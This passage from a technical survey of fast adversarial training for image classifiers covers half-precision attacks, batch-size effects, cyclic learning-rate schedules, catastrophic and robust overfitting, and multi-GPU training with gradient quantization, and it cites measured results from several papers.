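Wong and colleagues also used different settings for the two datasets, choosing from the preset mixed-precision levels in Apex, an add-on library from NVIDIA. For ImageNet they chose level O1, which converts individual operations to FP16. For CIFAR-10 they chose O2, which converts nearly the whole network, and turned loss scaling off. They found this slightly faster and reported no problems with small gradients on CIFAR-10. Someone who copies the CIFAR-10 settings to a larger batch or another dataset loses the protection of loss scaling.

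These savings were measured on GPUs released in 2018. Newer GPUs may gain less from half precision because they already use TF32 to speed up FP32 convolutions.

### Does a larger batch weaken the attack?

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, directly tested the effect of averaging the loss. They attacked four ordinary ImageNet classifiers (InceptionV3, Xception, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes. They used one-step and 32-step PGD attacks, each under an L2 limit and under the per-pixel limit, with batch sizes in powers of two from 1 to 128. They repeated every setting with averaged and summed losses and with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers, and averaged the results over five runs.

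With the averaged loss, attacks grew weaker as the batch grew. The success rate fell most for L2 PGD on InceptionV3, from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. The decline was smaller on ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and smaller under the per-pixel limit than under the L2 limit. Summing the loss removed it. Attacks in 16-bit arithmetic were weaker than 32-bit ones at every batch size, but at large batches a 16-bit attack with a summed loss was often stronger than a 32-bit attack with an averaged one.

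Redgrave and Crum attribute the decline to vanishing gradients, since averaging makes each image's gradient smaller. This fits the 16-bit results but not the 32-bit ones. Their L2 attack moves the image by

$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2}$$

If averaging divides the gradient by 128, it also divides the length in the denominator by 128, so the factor cancels. Underflow is also an implausible cause in FP32, because a gradient entry of 10⁻⁴ divided by 128 is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and FP32 can store numbers more than thirty orders of magnitude smaller. Some other part of the calculation must depend on the size of the gradient.

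A likely candidate is a safeguard against division by zero. Redgrave and Crum used TensorFlow's versions of the four networks, and TensorFlow's *tf.math.l2_normalize* never divides by less than 10⁻⁶. An image whose gradient has length 10⁻⁵ gets a full-length step if it is alone in its batch. In a batch of 128, averaging the loss shrinks that gradient to 7.8 × 10⁻⁸, so the function divides by 10⁻⁶ instead and the step is only 7.8% of its intended length. Each PGD step in the experiment is one-sixteenth of the L2 limit, so 32 of these shortened steps would move the image at most 16% of the allowed distance, unless the gradient grew along the way. Summing the loss instead of averaging it would restore the full step.

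Attack code often includes such safeguards. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, which copies tools from a popular attack library, contains the same constant, 10⁻¹², which also gives a minimum of 10⁻⁶ under a square root.

This would explain why the decline grows with the batch, why summing removes it and why it is strongest under the L2 limit. Mistakenly measuring the gradient length across the whole batch would also weaken large-batch attacks, but summing would not help because the averaging factor would still cancel. However, the paper doesn't describe how the attack computed the normalization, and its formulas include no minimum. A minimum length also would not explain the smaller decline under the per-pixel limit, where the formula uses only the sign. Recording how far each image moves at batch sizes of 1 and 128 would test the idea.

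Redgrave and Crum attacked only models that were already trained, so their experiment also doesn't show what happens during training. They warn that weakened attacks could make a trained model less robust, and that switching to a summed loss might require retuning the step size and momentum. No retuning is needed when the attack and the weight update compute separate losses, as in the code above.

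### Robustness after training with 16-bit attacks

Balaji and colleagues used FP16 for the attacks in training and FP32 for the final tests. They trained their ImageNet models against PGD-30 at ε = 16/255, with 32 images on each GPU. Under a 1,000-step attack at the same ε, which pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, ResNet-50 had 35.82% accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and 0.00% without adversarial training. So attacks in FP16 can produce a robust model at this scale, but they report no run with FP32 attacks, so it is unclear whether half precision lowered accuracy by a few points.

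The ImageNet results of Wong and colleagues are also encouraging but leave the same question open. Under a strong PGD attack at ε = 2/255, their mixed-precision FGSM model reached 43.43% accuracy and their single-precision "free" model 43.28%. At 4/255, the figures were 30.18% and 31.08%. Any loss from half precision is therefore probably small, but the two models also differ in training method and schedule. A direct test would train the same network twice, once with FP32 attacks and once with FP16 attacks, and evaluate both in FP32. Published results from such a test are hard to find.

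*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which trains robust versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, reports that FP32 attacks were significantly stronger than FP16 attacks in evaluations of finished models. It therefore uses FP32 in all its tests, which makes the measured robustness lower and more trustworthy.

Changing precision after the attack can also weaken it. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) computed attacks on speech recognizers and then ran the recognizers in FP32, FP16 or BF16. The attacks lost strength when the precision changed, and models trained in BF16 tended to resist them best. The paper proposes switching precision at random as a defence. This robustness may not last, since an attacker who knew about the switching could look for perturbations that work in all three formats. Attacks used to measure robustness should therefore be computed and tested in the same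 format.

Some numerical errors remain even in FP32. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how rounding distorts the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and derives a scaling factor that keeps the distortion small. On MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using the resulting loss were stronger than those using ordinary cross-entropy or three other losses. The improvement matters most for evaluation, but training attacks could use the same loss with little extra computation.

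### BF16 and FP8

BF16 makes most of these precautions unnecessary. It has the same range as FP32, so it can represent a pixel gradient of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ without loss scaling in either the attack or the update. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes BF16 as the default 16-bit format in many large-scale training frameworks and cites earlier findings that FP16 can be unstable even with loss scaling. Wong et al. and Balaji et al. used GPUs without hardware support for BF16, which NVIDIA introduced in its GPUs in 2020. On a newer GPU, the simplest choice is to change `torch.float16` to `torch.bfloat16` in the code above and remove the gradient scaler.

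BF16 has coarser steps than FP16, so an update can disappear when the weight is only about 256 times as large, compared with 2,048 times in FP16. This makes the FP32 master copy even more important. Rounding also affects the perturbation. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 values are 1/256 apart, almost exactly one level of an 8-bit image. If the first layer converts its input to BF16, a pixel value can shift by up to half a level, which is one-sixteenth of the perturbation limit at ε = 8/255 and a quarter of it at 2/255. FP16 steps in the same range are eight times smaller. Most networks normalize their inputs first, which changes these figures somewhat. Nobody seems to have measured whether this rounding affects robustness, but keeping the first layer in FP32 avoids it and adds little computation.

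FP8, which uses eight bits per number, is now common in research on training large language models. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several recipes, including the one for DeepSeek-V3, and finds that they depend on how the code scales each group of values before rounding. If one scale must cover a rare large value, the many small values in the group lose resolution. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) redesigned the network to reduce such outliers. They ran every matrix multiplication in its main blocks in FP8 and matched the results of BF16 training.

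*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) found that FP8 narrowed the range of settings in which language models train stably. It also notes that the only way to know whether an FP8 run matches BF16 is to do the BF16 run too, which cancels the savings from FP8.

FP8 would distort the small perturbations used in adversarial training of image classifiers. The common FP8 format has three mantissa bits, so its values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/16 apart, about twice the perturbation limit of 8/255. Rounding the input to FP8 would erase the perturbation for about half of the pixel values in that range and double it for the others. An FP8 recipe would have to keep at least the first layer in a finer format, and the attack's gradients would need testing as carefully as the weight gradients. Until someone publishes such a test, BF16 passes with FP32 weights and perturbations are the safer choice on hardware that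 supports BF16.

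## Shortening the run with cyclic learning rates and small images first

Half precision and an efficient attack loop make each pass faster. Training for fewer epochs also shortens the run, and the number of epochs needed depends largely on the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient in each weight update. Too low a rate makes training slow, and too high a rate makes the loss diverge. The conventional stepwise schedule holds the rate near 0.1 until accuracy stops improving, divides it by ten, and repeats this once or twice, which often takes a hundred epochs or more.

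### The triangular schedule

Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, proposed letting the learning rate rise as well as fall. A high rate may temporarily hurt accuracy, but it moves the weights quickly across flat regions of the loss, where small gradients would otherwise slow them down. On CIFAR-10, repeated cycles reached 81.4% accuracy in 25,000 updates, while the standard settings needed 70,000. A schedule that only lowered the rate reached 78.5% in the same 25,000 updates, so the rise seems to matter too.

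Fast adversarial training uses a single cycle for the whole run:

$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\cdot\dfrac{t}{pT} & 0\le t\le pT\\[2ex] \eta_{\max}\cdot\dfrac{T-t}{(1-p)T} & pT< t\le T\end{cases}$$

Here η(t) is the learning rate after t epochs, T is the length of the run, η_max is the highest rate, and p is the fraction of the run before the peak. With T = 30, p = 0.4 and η_max = 0.2, the rate reaches 0.1 at epoch 6, peaks at 0.2 at epoch 12 and falls back to 0.1 at epoch 21. Wong and colleagues describe this schedule with a peak at the midpoint, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) puts the peak two fifths of the way through.

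*Super-Convergence* (Smith and Topin, 2017) showed that a single learning rate cycle with a very high peak can shorten ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 91.3% accuracy in 50 epochs with one cycle and 90.3% in 800 epochs with a stepwise schedule. The gain was smaller for a DenseNet, which needed 150 epochs with one cycle to match 400 epochs of stepwise training.

To find the maximum rate, they use a short trial run called the learning-rate range test:

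1. Start training with a learning rate of zero or close to it.
2. Raise the rate linearly with every batch.
3. Plot test accuracy against the learning rate.
4. Take the rate at which accuracy peaks, just before it starts to fall, as η_max.

Wong and colleagues applied a simpler form of this test, choosing the largest rate at which the training loss didn't diverge. They settled on 0.2 for FGSM and PGD training and 0.04 for "free" training, all with batches of 128 images. (At much larger batches, cyclic schedules can fail altogether, which a later section covers.)

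Smith and Topin argue that a high learning rate already regularizes the network (discourages overfitting), so other forms of regularization should be reduced. Adversarial training does not follow this part of the original recipe. Wong and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.0005, the value that gave Pang and colleagues much better robust accuracy than 0.0001.

### Fast CIFAR-10 runs

These methods came to adversarial training through DAWNBench, a competition to train standard networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. Its best entries trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in minutes and ImageNet classifiers in hours. Wong and colleagues took cyclic learning rates and mixed precision from these entries and applied both to FGSM, PGD-7 and "free" training on one consumer GPU. For each method, they looked for the smallest number of epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under a PGD attack with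 50 steps and ten random restarts. The last two rows of the table give times for the original programs, run on the same hardware over their full schedules.

| Method | Epochs | Passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 2 | 25.36 | 6.34 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| "Free", 8 replays | 80 | 1 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| Original PGD-7 | 205 | 8 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |
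| Original "free" | 205 | 1 | 197.77 | 674.39 |

Multiplying epochs by passes per batch explains the first three training times. PGD-7 and "free" training both make 80 passes over the training set, so they take equally long. FGSM makes 30 passes.

The new PGD-7 run is 284 times as fast as the original, with 20.5 times fewer epochs and each epoch 13.9 times as fast. Some of this speedup comes from better engineering and some from training a different network, but the timings don't separate the network's effect from the others. Each epoch of "free" training sped up by a similar factor, 15, but the new schedule cut the number of epochs only by a factor of 2.6.

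Reaching 45% robust accuracy quickly is also easier than reaching 50%. FGSM training for 30 epochs took 12.17 minutes and gave 46.06%, only about a point more than 15 epochs gave. PGD-7 training for 40 epochs took 68.8 minutes and gave 50.69%, which is 4.6 points higher. These experiments give no evidence that more epochs of FGSM would have closed the gap.

### Small images first on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues borrowed two more techniques from the competition. They removed weight decay from the batch normalization layers and used progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. A convolution slides the same weights across an image of any size, so one network can train at every resolution. Halving the width and height of an image leaves a quarter of the pixels, so the convolutions need about a quarter of the arithmetic. Small images also leave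 room in memory for larger batches.

Their 15-epoch FGSM run has three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Image size | Time with mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | resized to 160 pixels | 2.01 h |
| 2 | 6 | resized to 352 pixels | 5.34 h |
| 3 | 3 | entire image | 4.80 h |

The learning rate follows a cycle, with a further tenfold cut in each of the last two phases. At phase 3 speed, all 15 epochs would take 24 hours, so resizing saves about half the time. Resizing speeds up attack passes as much as it does weight updates, since both run on the same small images.

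"Free" training doesn't adapt as well to these techniques. Wong and colleagues applied them with three replays of each batch, and doubled the epochs from 15 to 30 to match FGSM's computation. Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 27.81%, compared with 31.08% for the original 92-epoch version and 30.18% for FGSM. With only 15 epochs, accuracy fell to 22.25%.

A likely reason is that the run makes so few passes through the data. Thirty epochs with three replays amount to only ten passes, compared with 15 for FGSM and 23 for the original "free" run. Wong and colleagues warn that they didn't tune the tricks for "free" training and that more epochs might recover the lost robustness, but the extra epochs would also use up the time saved.

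### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, which PGD training with many steps mostly avoids. Robust accuracy under a multi-step attack falls to near zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the one-step training attack rises. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23 of plain FGSM training, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

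They traced the failure to the assumption behind FGSM, that the loss is close to linear within the perturbation limit. To measure how well this holds, they compared the pixel gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly shifted copy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is random noise between −ε and ε added to each pixel value, not the learning rate. This gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the limit and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. After that, one step along the gradient no longer finds a harmful perturbation, so the network trains on nearly harmless images.

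Wong and colleagues found that plain FGSM, which starts from the clean image, ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, and that a random start prevented this. They suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every pixel value to +ε or −ε, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety doesn't seem to matter. They argue instead that a random start shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. For a random start followed by a step of size α and clipping, the root-mean-square length over d pixel values is

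$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

A plain FGSM perturbation has length ε√d. For a random start with the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the formula gives 0.89ε√d, equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. With α = 2ε it gives ε√d again, and Wong and colleagues saw robust accuracy collapse to 0.00% at that step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM at a step of 7/255 and reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

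Shortening the perturbation only raises the ε at which training collapses. In their experiments, the random start extended the range in which FGSM training works from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. On ImageNet, under the 15-epoch schedule, even plain FGSM didn't collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255, but training with a random start collapsed after three epochs at 6/255.

### How the schedule affects collapse

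Longer runs collapse more often. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM training with a random start on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 75. Across 25 random seeds, every run collapsed before epoch 70. Runs that lasted past the first cut still beat the 30-epoch cyclic schedule at their best point, so longer training would be worthwhile if it could avoid the collapse.

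Tests every ten batches in the last five epochs of the 30-epoch cyclic schedule showed that even a successful run briefly lost its robustness, then regained it within a few batches. An unsuccessful run collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered. Testing only at the end of each epoch misses these short collapses, which may be why earlier work credited the random start with preventing them. A short schedule therefore seems to work partly because it ends before a permanent collapse becomes likely.

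The effect of the learning rate is less clear. Li and colleagues think that low rates late in training make collapse more likely because the network can fit the weak attack better. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, instead attributes collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that destroys robustness but barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. Pan tested this by measuring loss and accuracy at steps from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

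By that explanation, higher rates should make the weights drift faster. Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 of a 100-epoch cycle. The rate was still rising then if the cycle used PyTorch's default, which peaks 30% of the way through. This doesn't fit well with low rates being the only cause, although Li and colleagues used a random start and Pan didn't. Either way, the maximum rate has to be tuned for each method. The usual range test won't catch a collapse, because the training loss can look normal or even improve. Measuring PGD accuracy on a held-out batch during the test would catch it.

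### Catching or preventing a collapse

Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. This raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training from 0.00% to 38.86%, still well below a healthy run. An attack that is too weak can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 was collapsing. Three steps of that size move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, so ten steps are a safer choice. The collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch, so a check after each epoch finds it only afterwards, and the program needs to keep earlier copies of the weights.

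Li and colleagues repaired the model instead of stopping. They measured PGD accuracy on a held-out batch every 20 batches, and if it had dropped by more than ten points, they trained with PGD-10 until it recovered. This made longer schedules possible. They also tried the repaired FGSM method for 70 epochs followed by at most ten epochs of PGD. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the same network, with robust accuracy measured under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

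| Training | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 30-epoch cycle | 46.14% | 12.35 |
| FGSM with PGD repairs, stepwise schedule | 48.43% | 28.32 |
| FGSM with PGD repairs, then PGD | 53.09% | 40.73 |
| PGD throughout, stepwise schedule | 51.74% | 166.45 |

Switching to PGD near the end looks like the best option here, since it gave slightly more robustness than PGD throughout in a quarter of the time. The result also held on a larger network, WRN-34-10, where switching reached 55.13% robustness against 54.10% for PGD throughout.

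Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevent collapse by adding GradAlign, a penalty for low gradient alignment. Training with it didn't collapse in 200-epoch runs, or in shorter runs at ε = 32/255, but it took about three times as long as FGSM training. That removes much of FGSM's speed advantage over PGD-7, which takes four times as long per epoch.

Pan's remedy adds almost no computation. When accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images drops too far, it replaces the weights with their running average, which stayed robust through the collapse. Combined with a stronger one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its runs, the remedy reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, none of which collapsed, with roughly half the computation of PGD training. However, Pan reports that resetting fails with plain FGSM, because the average eventually drifts as well.

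### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a problem that develops more slowly, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under PGD-10 on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. It fell to 48.6% by the end of the run, even though robustness on the training images kept improving. They found robust overfitting on four datasets. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, further training of a public model lowered its robust accuracy from a best of 37.3% to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs.

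Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting differ in speed and in how they are detected. A stronger attack on the training images exposes a catastrophic collapse. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, under the same attack used in training. It can also occur in FGSM runs that never collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented collapse, but robustness on test images still fell slightly when training continued past 30 epochs. They conclude that the two problems need separate remedies.

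*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both cases occur because the network forgets features common to several classes. Its measure of these features drops sharply after a collapse, but the drop alone doesn't show that forgetting them causes the loss of robustness.

A short cyclic schedule can avoid robust overfitting by ending before it sets in. Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 50 epochs on one cycle and finished at 46.8% robust accuracy. A 200-epoch stepwise run peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%, and they had to reduce the step size for that run from 10/255 to 7/255 to prevent a catastrophic collapse. The length needs care because too few epochs undertrain the network and too many cause robust overfitting.

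In PGD training over 200 epochs, the best model from the cyclic schedule was less robust than the best model from the stepwise schedule, and stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made the result worse. A stepwise schedule with early stopping may therefore be better for training the most robust PGD model. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point and reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint in the run.

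The original PGD-7 run continued for about a hundred epochs after robustness probably peaked. Stopping at the peak would have halved the run, so early stopping alone could account for about a factor of two in the 20.5-fold cut in epochs.

### Schedules in 2026

Recent work still uses a single cycle but makes it much longer. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast methods under the same setup, training each for 100 epochs with PyTorch's one-cycle schedule and batches of 128. It keeps a running average of the weights, smooths the training labels, and tests the model that had the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a ResNet-18 trained with three random seeds.

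| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 min |
| "Free" | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 min |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 min |
| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 min |

FGSM with a random start varies widely between seeds at this training length, as expected from the findings of Li and colleagues. N-FGSM, which *SORA* describes as using larger random noise and no clipping step, takes the same compute and varies far less. LIET, another one-step method, comes within half a point of PGD with weight averaging in 37% of the time. Weight averaging adds six points to PGD for about a minute of extra training, a much larger gain than most changes to the attack give.

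## Splitting the work across many GPUs

Even with faster passes and fewer epochs, a large run can take days on one machine. Zhang and colleagues measured 6,022 seconds per epoch for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a four-step attack on a six-GPU machine, or about 50 hours for 30 epochs. Data parallelism shortens the run by giving each GPU its own share of the batch. The GPUs can compute their parts of the attack almost independently, but they have to exchange weight gradients once per update, and on a slow network that exchange can take longer than all the computation.

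### One update on several GPUs

Every GPU holds a full copy of the network with the same weights. With M GPUs and B images on each, one update runs as follows.

1. Each GPU loads its own B images.
2. It attacks them with K passes through its own copy of the network.
3. It runs one more pass on the finished adversarial images to get a weight gradient, averaged over its B images.
4. The GPUs exchange their weight gradients and compute the overall average.
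5. Every GPU applies the same averaged gradient, so the copies stay identical.

In symbols, GPU i computes gᵢ, and all of them then use ĝ:

$$g_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_{ij}+\delta_{ij},\,y_{ij}),\qquad \hat g=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i$$

Because every GPU has the same number of images, the average of the M averages equals the average over the global batch of M × B images. Apart from rounding, random noise and batch normalization, the update matches the one a single GPU would make if it processed the whole batch.

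Step 2 needs no communication. With batch normalization in evaluation mode, the gradient for one image's pixels depends only on that image, its label and the weights, and the GPU already has all three.

Zhang and colleagues' timings support this. On six machines, communication took 898 seconds per epoch with the four-step attack and 859 seconds with FGSM, although the four-step attack makes five passes per update and FGSM makes two. They also trained on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, using 12 machines with one GPU each. In that setup, communication took 86 seconds per epoch for a ResNet-18 and 302 seconds for a wider network, with either PGD or FGSM.

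### Parameter servers and all-reduce

GPUs can average their gradients in two main ways. With a parameter server, all the GPUs send their gradients to a central machine, which averages them and sends the result back. With all-reduce, the GPUs compute the average among themselves.

GPUs usually sum their gradients with ring all-reduce. M GPUs form a circle, and each cuts its gradient into M pieces. In each round, every GPU passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on in the next round. After M−1 rounds, each piece has been summed across all the GPUs, and another M−1 rounds carry the finished sums around the circle. Each GPU sends 2(M−1)/M times the size of the gradient in total, which is less than twice its size however many GPUs take part. A central server has to receive and send more data with each added GPU.

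ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so its gradient takes 102 MB in FP32. In a ring of six machines, each would send 170 MB per update. Zhang and colleagues connected their machines with 1 Gbps ethernet, which carries at most 125 MB per second, so each update needs at least 1.4 seconds of communication. Their global batch of 3,072 images gives about 417 updates per epoch, or at least 570 seconds of communication. The measured 898 seconds is 1.6 times this minimum, which is plausible for a real network.

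A larger batch on each GPU would mean fewer exchanges per epoch, but it would also enlarge the global batch, which can cost accuracy.

### Two early systems

The first large distributed runs used many GPUs with few images on each. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) brought PGD training to ImageNet with 53 workers, each with one P100 GPU and a batch of 32 images, and 17 parameter servers running on CPUs. Each update combined the gradients of 50 workers, for a global batch of 1,600 images. The other three workers were backups, presumably so that a few slow machines wouldn't delay the rest. Training an InceptionV3 network took about six days.

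Kannan and colleagues also tried asynchronous updates, in which the servers apply each gradient as it arrives without waiting for the other workers. By the time a gradient arrives, other workers have changed the weights, so with 53 workers a typical gradient would be about 50 updates out of date. The group found that the model converged poorly and kept the synchronous version.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used synchronous updates on 128 V100 GPUs with 32 images each, for a global batch of 4,096. The attack took 30 steps at ε = 16/256, so each update needed 31 forward-backward passes. Training for 110 epochs took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152.

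These figures give about 34,000 updates for ResNet-101, at four seconds per update. The GPUs exchange weight gradients once per update, so even an exchange lasting a fifth of a second would take up only 5% of the time.

Kannan and colleagues' model, trained with plain adversarial training, had 3.9% accuracy under the strongest of their white-box attacks (attacks with full access to the model), while the plain ResNet-101 of Xie and colleagues kept 49.7% under ten-step PGD. The gap can't be credited to the extra GPUs, because the networks, training recipes and test attacks also differed. Xie and colleagues' result does show that the larger batch and distributed set-up didn't prevent the model from becoming robust.

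### What six machines saved

Zhang and colleagues used a smaller setup of six machines, each with six V100 GPUs, connected by ordinary ethernet. Each machine processed 512 images per update, about 85 per GPU. The table gives their times per epoch for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Speedups are relative to one machine with the same attack, and the last column excludes communication.

| Attack | One machine | Six machines | Of which communication | Speedup | Speedup without communication |
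|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4 steps | 6,022 s | 1,960 s | 898 s | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| FGSM | 1,544 s | 1,109 s | 859 s | 1.4 | 6.2 |

Computation sped up almost sixfold on six machines, but communication then took 46% of the PGD epoch and 77% of the FGSM epoch. For FGSM, six times the hardware shortened the epoch by only 28%, so each epoch used 4.3 times as many GPU-hours. The larger batch also lowered the PGD model's robust accuracy by about two percentage points.

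The 6.2× speedup for FGSM is more than six machines can provide. Either the timings vary somewhat from run to run, or some of the communication happened during the backward pass. In the second case, subtracting all the communication time from the total also removes some computation time, which inflates the speedup.

A slow network also removes much of the speed advantage of a one-step attack. An FGSM epoch was 3.9 times as fast as a PGD epoch on a single machine, but only 1.8 times as fast on six machines. Based on the number of passes, the ratio on one machine should be 2.5, so the two programs probably also differ in something else, such as precision or image size.

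The table below extends the PGD timings to other numbers of attack steps. It assumes that each pass takes a fifth of the measured computing time, or 212 seconds per epoch on six machines and 1,204 seconds on one, and that communication stays at 898 seconds. Only the four-step row comes from a measurement. The last column replaces the ethernet with a fast interconnect on which communication takes 15 seconds per epoch.

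| Attack steps | Passes | Computation | Communication share | Speedup, ethernet | Speedup, fast interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 212 s | 81% | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 425 s | 68% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,062 s | 46% | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 8 | 1,699 s | 35% | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,336 s | 28% | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 31 | 6,584 s | 12% | 5.0 | 5.7 |

On this hardware, ordinary training would gain almost no speed from five extra machines, while PGD-30 would run five times as fast. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the 128-GPU system of Xie and colleagues, where the 30 attack steps made computation take much longer than communication.

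The 15 seconds come from Zhang and colleagues' second cluster, which also had six machines with six V100s each. It used InfiniBand between machines and NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs, inside each one. Communication fell from 898 to 15 seconds for PGD and from 859 to 15 for FGSM. If the computing time stayed the same, a PGD epoch would take about 1,077 seconds and an FGSM epoch about 265, and FGSM would regain its full speed advantage. Robust accuracy was 38.55% for PGD, against 38.45% on ethernet, and 41.70% for FGSM, against 40.27%. FGSM results varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so neither difference means much.

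### Sending fewer bits

Those without a fast interconnect can send less data instead. Gradient quantization rounds each entry of the gradient to one of a few levels before sending it. Zhang and colleagues used a randomized version with b bits, which allows s = 2ᵇ levels. For a gradient g with entries gᵢ, each machine sends the length ‖g‖₂ once, and for every entry its sign and a level:

$$Q(g_i)=\lVert g\rVert_2\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\cdot\xi_i,\qquad
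\xi_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{l+1}{s} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{s|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_2}-l\\[2ex] \dfrac{l}{s} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here l is the whole number for which |gᵢ|/‖g‖₂ lies between l/s and (l+1)/s. Suppose s = 4 and an entry is 0.3 of the gradient's length, so l = 1. The rule rounds it up to 0.5 with probability 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and down to 0.25 otherwise. The average result is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, the original value, so the errors of different machines partly cancel.

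Random rounding adds noise, which can be large because a gradient has many entries. In a vector with 25.6 million entries of similar size, each is about 0.0002 of the vector's norm. With 8 bits, the lowest nonzero level is 1/256 of the norm, or 0.0039, so about 95% of the entries would round to zero and the other 5% would become 20 times too large. With 16 bits, the levels are 0.000015 apart, and a typical entry is 13 levels above zero. Quantizing each layer separately would reduce the noise because each layer has fewer entries.

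The table shows the measured effect on the ResNet-50 runs. "8, both ways" means a parameter server also quantizes the average before sending it back.

| Bits | PGD, clean | PGD, robust | PGD, communication | FGSM, clean | FGSM, robust | FGSM, communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 898 s | 58.02% | 40.27% | 859 s |
| 16 | 61.77% | 38.40% | 850 s | 54.71% | 39.29% | 849 s |
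| 8 | 56.53% | 37.90% | 592 s | 50.11% | 36.38% | 594 s |
| 8, both ways | 53.09% | 34.59% | 1,091 s | 48.27% | 33.20% | 1,013 s |

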